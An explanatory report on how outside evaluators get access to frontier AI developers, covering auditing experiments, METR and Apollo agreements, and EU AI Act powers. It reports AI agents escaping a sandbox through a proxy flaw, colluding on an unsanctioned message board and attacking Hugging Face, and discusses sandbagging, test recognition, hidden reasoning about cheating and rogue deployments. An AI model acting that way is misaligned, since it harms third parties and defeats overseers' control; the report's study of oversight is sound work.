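In the third task, auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. The researchers took the lies from an existing collection, in which the models had been told to deceive. They measured how often an auditor rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply, so a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

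| What the auditor had | Average result |
|---|---|
| 3,000 replies, no activations | 0.90 |
| 100 replies, activations from one layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 replies, activations from one layer | 0.98 |

Activations from a single layer therefore helped more than collecting 30 times as many replies. Further layers added 0.01 or less on average, so a developer wouldn't have to reveal much for this purpose.

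But the auditors were much worse at detecting kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. Those with the most access and data averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on others, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something. On one kind, they did no better than guessing for two of the models. This is a serious weakness, because an evaluator doesn't know beforehand how a new model might lie and usually wouldn't have a collection of its lies to train an auditor on.

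The results on unequal treatment support people who defend black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the necessary minimum. Such access shows how a system behaves in practice, works with any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), the blogger mathbabe, who does black-box audits professionally, calls Casper and colleagues' paper a weird result of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia.

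The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. To find out whether hiring software turns down more women than men, an auditor needs to examine its decisions. But she can't rely on a model's answers to find out whether it is concealing an ability. Even then, deeper access is justified only if its benefits outweigh its burdens. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), which tests the use of internal evidence in audit reports, explicitly does not claim that white-box access improves audits in general.

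### What evaluators got in recent tests

In all these experiments, the researchers used models they had trained themselves or could download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a leading developer's closed model. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements.

Some evaluators have had part of what AL2 requires. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government institutes AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters. They also shared the filters' scores, details of how the safeguards worked and known weaknesses, which helped the institutes find others.

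Evaluators have had much less time than any of the three levels requires. Apollo Research and AISI each got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, instead of 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 working days.

The sandbagging experiment gives some idea of how much evaluators can learn in a week. The 160 person-hours in the first round came to 40 to 53 hours for each member of the blue team, or slightly more than a normal working week. The team had prepared most of its methods beforehand and still misjudged four of the five models. However, the red team had set out to fool it, which a developer normally wouldn't do.

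Time was also short after an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers couldn't send prompts to the main model involved. So even on site, they could do less with that model than an evaluator with black-box access.

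### Depth without handing over the model

A developer can keep the weights, its most valuable asset, on its own computers and still give an evaluator much of the access she would have with a copy.

One way to provide deeper access is a research interface, which lets the evaluator send instructions to the model remotely. She might ask for the activations at a certain layer, or have the developer's computers fine-tune the model on her data. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if she can run any test she likes but can't copy the weights.

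Nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. Scores can reveal details of a model's size and design, and certain combinations of internal values might allow someone to reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore has a reason to refuse some requests, but the evaluator can't tell whether a given refusal is about security. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes.

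Alternatively, the developer can give the evaluator a mock model. She writes her tests on the mock, and the developer runs them on the real model. This protects the weights well, but a test that works on the mock may fail on the real model, and she may find it hard to see why.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read its data. An evaluator could test a model there without seeing the weights or showing the developer her questions, so the developer couldn't train the model to pass. As of January 2026, though, such tools required everyone involved to be online at the same time and were still too inefficient for routine use on large models. An enclave also protects only what is inside it, so results that leave it can still leak information, just as they can from an interface.

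Finally, the evaluator can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. There she can use the weights directly, which is faster and more flexible than working through any interface. Other industries have precedents for this, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. But on-site work is expensive for small organisations, and the developer has to find staff to supervise it.

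Developers can limit the damage from a leak by giving each evaluator only the access she needs, recording what she does and closing her account on an agreed date. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also recommends time-limited access and offers a matrix for weighing types of access against their security risks.

These precautions don't stop a visitor from remembering what she has seen. Developers already have confidentiality agreements with their employees and could ask evaluators to sign similar ones. But an employee who breaks the agreement can lose her job, and Casper and colleagues doubt that developers could deter outside evaluators from leaks as strongly unless the law gave them a way to do so.

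## On what terms do companies let evaluators inside?

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They can study a model during training, read internal records and question the people who wrote them. Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October 2026, and OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations the following month. Both companies acted voluntarily, so their contracts determine what the evaluators can examine and how much the public hears about it.

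### Why a test before release comes too late

Outside evaluators have usually received a new model shortly before its release, when most of the training was over. METR argued in a January 2025 post, listed in its *Updates*, that testing before deployment is "not an adequate framework" for managing AI risk. A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers can, and a test at the end of that period is too late to prevent accidents during it.

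The results of such tests are also hard to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to learn much from the results beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, told NPR that the problem gets worse as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can affect the outcome.

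In May 2026, Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluators need deeper access to deal with models that recognise a test, its main concern and one it had already raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators could, for example, examine how a model was trained. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. The model may learn not to cheat, or it may only learn not to write about it, and either version could pass a test before release. An evaluator with the training records could compare earlier and later versions of the model and see when the cheating stopped, or when the model stopped mentioning it.

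Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could. But it argues that spotting a model that secretly works against its developer takes different skills from building models, and that a specialist group can develop those skills by working for several companies. That requires outside assessment to become normal practice across the industry. Apollo adds that an outsider could read sensitive records and publish only the conclusion, which would make a developer's safety claims more credible without revealing its secrets.

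The Hugging Face incident made earlier scrutiny more urgent. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw they found in a package-registry proxy (a server that fetches software components for other machines), then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions by the agents, and that they touched four accounts on four outside services. The damage came from the developer's own testing, which evaluators cannot inspect if they see only models that are about to be released.

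### METR's terms in early 2026

METR had been testing models with developers since 2023, at first without guaranteed access. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, companies had let it pilot some informal tests and given it computing credits, but it did not yet have formal arrangements. Some later agreements required METR to submit its reports to the company for approval.

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR tried to get better terms from several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that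 in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its own secrets could appear in public. METR then wrote the public version, sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and made small edits in response.

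Until it approved the use of its private information, a company could still leave the project without METR disclosing it. A company with something embarrassing to hide had the most reason to leave, and readers would not have known it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, which it calls a subjective judgment.

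METR is unusually open about how its need for good relationships with the companies affected its work. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons to. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't learn from the report which of the four is the most careful. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in this account suggests they are wrong.

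METR could be blunter when it reviewed a single company. Earlier in May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up at an earlier stage of automation. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so evaluators do not always lose access after a harsh review.

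### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

On 28 July, about two weeks after the break-in, METR published a plan for investigating misbehaving agents. It covered the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. Investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study whether training had encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

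METR's *Featured Research* lists its report on the incident under 26 August and describes the work as a partnership with OpenAI. Redwood Research also took part. The investigators could not prompt the main model involved, so they had to rely heavily on records of what the agents had already done.

Even so, METR learned things that Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers, although news reports often describe them as trying to cheat. If METR is right, hiding the answer keys better would not have been enough to remove the motive.

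In a separate OpenAI pilot at the same time, from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. AI companies fear that visiting evaluators could take secrets to rivals. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. The *Frontier Risk Report* had better terms on this point, because METR could mention important removals.

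### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Among other measures, he proposed that leading developers embed outside evaluators, and he named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. Both men meant access like an employee's, far more than either company had given METR in earlier arrangements.

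In late September, Donald Trump met executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, who signed a document known as the White House accord. Among other things, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR describes the steps as voluntary and says the document was a sign that there would be no government regulation for now.

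The accord covers more companies than the September pledges but commits them to less. A company might satisfy its wording by letting an auditor visit for a week and read the documents she is given, whereas Amodei and Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access. The accord also leaves unclear whether the evaluator can publish anything.

Publication became the main problem when the companies started to negotiate. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be evidence about risk. For example, a new training method that makes a model much more capable is commercially valuable, and an evaluator would also want to warn people about it.

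On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This may matter as much as the computers, because a newcomer rarely knows which of thousands of documents to open. But encouragement falls short of the private interviews METR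 had proposed, since an engineer may still worry about who will hear what she said.

Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but it can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because a public complaint might do more damage than the information itself.

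News reports differ on how well protected customer data, legally privileged documents and details of Anthropic's model design are. Reuters describes all three as off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes them as information Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. The difference matters most for model design. If METR can see the design but not publish it, it can still use it to judge how dangerous the model is and report that judgement, whereas without access it may miss a danger without knowing it.

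METR is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | What the evaluator can examine | Can it publish without Anthropic's approval? | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow question | No | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Yes, with redactions that it can dispute in public | None so far |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Yes, on similar terms | METR |

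SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Starting a new partner on a small project is sensible, but it means SecureBio is reviewing a company that will decide whether to give it more access, and it needs that company's permission to publish the review.

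### A report with most of its best evidence removed

On 5 November METR published two reports on Anthropic, one of which shows how redaction can affect a report. Both came from a project studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The project had started before the embedded team arrived and ran on different terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and that they held about fifteen interviews.

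METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based the estimate mainly on benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Across models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent.

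In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it found that the public version of the report understated how fast things were speeding up. In May, METR could say only that Anthropic's argument was weak. This time it had seen the private version and a lot of other internal data, so it could say in which direction the public version was misleading, which is good evidence for the value of access.

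The public can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. The assessment includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

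The redactions affected some of the most important claims. METR said it had seen no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would slow Anthropic down significantly in the next 12 months. Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether such shortages will slow development, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

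Some of the evidence that remained is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR itself had warned in May that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

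Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about.

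His safety argument is serious, because a description of how to accelerate AI research would be useful to anyone who wanted to do it. But a company would also want to withhold such a description for commercial reasons just before a planned stock-market flotation. METR could tell which reason lay behind a particular redaction but an outsider can't, so METR's right to dispute redactions in public would be most useful in such cases.

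A review that METR published two weeks earlier had a very different outcome. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This review was published intact despite its worse terms, while the later one, which METR could complain about, lost most of its best evidence. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and had fewer secrets to reveal. As evaluators get deeper access, they will learn more that companies want to keep private, so the rules on redaction will matter more.

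### Should evaluators publish the evidence or only the verdict?

The November report is also a test of Apollo's idea that an outsider can read confidential material and publish only the conclusion. This works well if the conclusion is simple and the methods are well established. An accountant can report that a company's cash balance is correct without publishing its bank statements, because there is an agreed way to check the balance.

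*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI safety is nowhere near that stage. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. A model may do well on a safety test only because training taught it to do well on that test. She worries that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it, and that nobody can develop proper standards while the public has to rely on private judgment.

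METR's experience at Anthropic supports her. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who never saw this evidence, might have interpreted it differently. METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal.

If evaluators published everything, companies would stop giving them access. As a compromise, a second group of evaluators could see the full evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether they agree with the first. This would cost more and increase the risk of leaks, but readers would no longer have to depend on one organisation's judgment.

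### What OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called the first phase of its embedded assessments. In the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI said that each assessor would get what its evaluation needed from "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, monitoring systems, training data, versions of models saved during training, and conversations with the staff responsible.

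Apollo has a team of six, who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Models do not do so even when strong tests try to provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model were reasoning about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

These claims are specific enough to be wrong, which partly answers Cotra's complaint. They also show what embedded access adds, since an outsider with a chatbot account could make some progress on the second claim but would need OpenAI's records of training and internal use to assess the first and third.

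METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. METR can sample saved versions of the model, read its training records, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It chooses its own priorities, but only within that run. METR and OpenAI still had only a preliminary agreement on the second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

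Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point. An evaluator that mainly helps the developer's staff is closer to a consultant than an auditor, though its work could still make the models safer.

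The table compares four arrangements in which evaluators worked inside a developer.

| Arrangement | Team and time | Contact with staff | What the company can remove | What the evaluators can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two people, three weeks | Some technical staff | Sensitive information, from a broad summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
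| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, August–October | Equivalent of 2.5 people, eleven weeks | About 15 interviews | Anything not already public | That it happened, and whether it affected important findings |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrowly defined categories | Can dispute it in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Yes, but with limits on what Apollo can publish | Confidential information, including evidence | Can explain how it affects the conclusions |

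If everyone works full time, the first arrangement in the table comes to six person-weeks, METR's study to about 28 and Apollo's project to about 100. That is a big increase in a few months, and more than any evaluator had received for a test before release. But when access is limited in time, a problem may be discovered after the evaluators have left. SC Media's commentary recommends that testing contracts include a right to re-examine earlier runs if someone later finds that the test was set up wrongly. A similar right could let embedded evaluators reopen their conclusions when new evidence appears.

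### OpenAI's rule on what employees say

Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI turned off a monitor for a week during training because it was producing too many false alarms. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's logs and, if it found one, publish the finding subject to the usual redactions. If nobody had kept the logs, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers that the company had declined to confirm something relevant, but not what.

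OpenAI has a reasonable case for the rule. An engineer may misremember or know only some of the facts, and a false claim in a respected evaluator's report would be hard to correct. Courts and newspapers also look for corroboration. Formal attestation also helps readers, because it puts the company on record and would make a later denial embarrassing.

But the rule gives OpenAI the most control when employees know something that isn't written down, which is also when they are most useful. To ask for an attestation, Apollo would have to tell the company what it had heard. If only three people could have known about the monitor, their managers might guess who had talked. An engineer who foresees this may decide to say nothing, and nobody would know what Apollo had missed. News reports of METR's agreement with Anthropic mention no equivalent rule.

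OpenAI promised Apollo not to request redactions solely because a finding is unfavourable. The promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding will often also contain confidential information. Apollo's best protection is that it can tell readers how much a redaction weakens the conclusions.

### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations don't provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged, since OpenAI is giving each assessor selected resources for a particular project. He still welcomes the agreements, calls the organisations credible, and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable and that other critics objected to the limits on access.

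OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, but he takes the lack of any mention of Altman's 12 September pledge as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from it. He hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to something stronger.

The published terms support his reading so far. An employee on a safety team can follow a suspicion from one project to the next, whereas METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. If METR traced a problem to an earlier run, it would apparently need a new agreement to pursue it. OpenAI calls this a first phase, which leaves room to do more, and its pledge had no deadline, so it is hard to say that the company has broken it. Anthropic's terms are closer to what the two chief executives promised, although they too withhold or protect some of what employees can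 see.

OpenAI's approach has advantages. It brings in four organisations with different skills, so Apollo or Transluce may notice something METR missed. At Anthropic, only METR had employee-level access by mid-October. Narrow assignments also make it easier for readers to see whether an assessor answered its assigned question.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. An embedded evaluator has a reason not to annoy the developer, because the developer can end its access. Even METR, which has published several unfavourable findings, admits that its need for good relationships has influenced what it challenges.

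Payment is a separate problem. Anthropic, for example, named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Anthropic and Accenture already had a large commercial relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to help companies use Claude, along with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other businesses adopt the model that Faculty will evaluate. A finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

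An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture would clearly fail this test because it sells Claude, and readers can't know whether that affected a judgment by the specialists at Faculty, whom it employs. Accenture's supporters could reply that those specialists don't sell Claude themselves, and that a big consultancy can supply more staff than a small non-profit. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are not yet settled, and it has been discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

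METR is the main example of an evaluator funded separately from AI companies. It relies mostly on donations, says it has never taken funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so an independent evaluator can evidently raise substantial money from other sources. Some of its funding comes from governments, including support from AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office.

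METR still isn't fully independent of the companies. They give it free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. More importantly, they decide whether METR gets inside access, such as to Anthropic's training records, and donations can't secure that access the way they can replace a fee.

Sceptics might also suspect METR of the opposite bias, an inclination to find danger, because its stated mission rests on the view that people could lose control of advanced AI and its donors presumably share that concern. The November study offers some evidence against this. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team was surprised to find a substantial acceleration.

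Goodfire has a different possible conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An evaluator whose client might become its owner has a stronger reason than most to stay on good terms with that client, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

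### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. These examiners get to know the bank well enough to notice when something changes, which is also the main advantage of embedding evaluators at a developer.

The comparison with bank examiners is weaker on staffing. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from security specialists. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the access but said that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures that regulators have refined over decades. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience of security audits, two people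 find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and nobody knows about the rest. He wants Anthropic to add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns a security-testing company, was more enthusiastic and called the agreement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

Krell's objection is strongest if readers treat METR's silence as reassurance. The team's small size doesn't matter if METR reports that Anthropic ignored a warning, but if METR reports no problems, readers need to know which parts of the company it examined. METR has said it will openly describe the scope and limits of its work, which should help.

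Bank examiners also have powers that METR lacks. They work for a regulator, and a bank can't choose its examiners or decide to go without them next year. If they find a serious problem, the regulator can order the bank to fix it. METR can publish what it finds, within the limits of its contract, and Anthropic can then decide what to do about it.

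## Which laws oblige developers to admit evaluators?

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises AI developers, has the powers most like a bank examiner's. It can demand documents from a developer, send experts to examine a model, and fine a developer that refuses. American state laws on AI safety rely mostly on developers' own reports. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test new models only with the developers' agreement.

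### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, the versatile kind behind chatbots and agents. It places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk" because they could cause large-scale harm. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

The Commission usually starts by using its power under Article 91 of the Act to ask a developer for documents and other information. It has to give the purpose of the request, a deadline and a warning about fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole system, because the Office can't judge whether developers comply without reliable information about their models.

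If the answers aren't enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself, under the power set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can do this to check whether a developer is complying or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

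Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the computers it runs on, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access the developer's own employees have. This goes beyond the deepest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed for outside evaluators. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

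The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This prevents the developer from seeing the questions and training its next model to answer them. But without logs, the developer has no record of whether an expert copied something she shouldn't have. The regulation therefore requires the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing her.

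### Who the Commission can send

The Commission chooses the experts, which removes the main conflict of interest in the voluntary agreements. It can issue an open call, keep a standing list, use ordinary public procurement or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The developer can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but it has no veto.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This includes contracts with developers other than the one being evaluated. METR and Apollo Research both signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, which could count against them, although the regulation doesn't automatically exclude them. Evaluators with the most experience inside developers will often have the most contracts for the Commission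 to consider.

The appointed expert also has to keep sensitive information confidential. She could see more than METR's team at Anthropic, but would probably have less freedom to tell the public what she saw. The Commission would receive her findings and could act on them, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said so on 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage.

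An independent researcher can't use any of these powers herself. She can submit a complaint through an online tool, or try to persuade the Scientific Panel to issue an alert, but the Commission decides whether to investigate.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office, gives it as 24 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and how models are monitored after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

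Every company asked about safety had replied by November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press.

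The Commission has good reason to run evaluations as well as ask questions. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't seem to know what their own agents are doing. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, but an expert with access to its records might find it. So far, though, the Commission has announced only requests for information. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen describes these as the usual first step, which an investigation could follow. So nobody yet knows how well the Commission's power to require access works, or whether a developer would fight it in court.

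The Hugging Face incident is already a likely subject for such a fight. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some specialists think it doesn't cover the incident, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that, while the Commission won't apply the Act during testing, the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

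Even on the Commission's reading, the Office might not be able to examine an unreleased model until something goes wrong. Embedded evaluators can examine such models earlier, if the developer lets them. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations.

### Does the AI Act require outside testing?

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but its preamble accepts either internal or independent external testing. Virkkunen went further than the Act's wording when she told Portuguese journalists that it obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. When a draft of the Code of Practice first included an expectation of outside audits, The Decoder noted that the Act did not provide for them.

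The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* shows developers one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to two kinds of outside testing.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Qualified evaluators who are independent of the developer | An "adequate number" of independent evaluators, under selection criteria that the developer publishes |
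| Access to the model | As appropriate, its word scores, activations and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | As appropriate, hidden instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results | Not specified |
| Time | At least 20 working days for most risks | Not specified |
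| Resources | Adequate computing power and engineering support | Free access |
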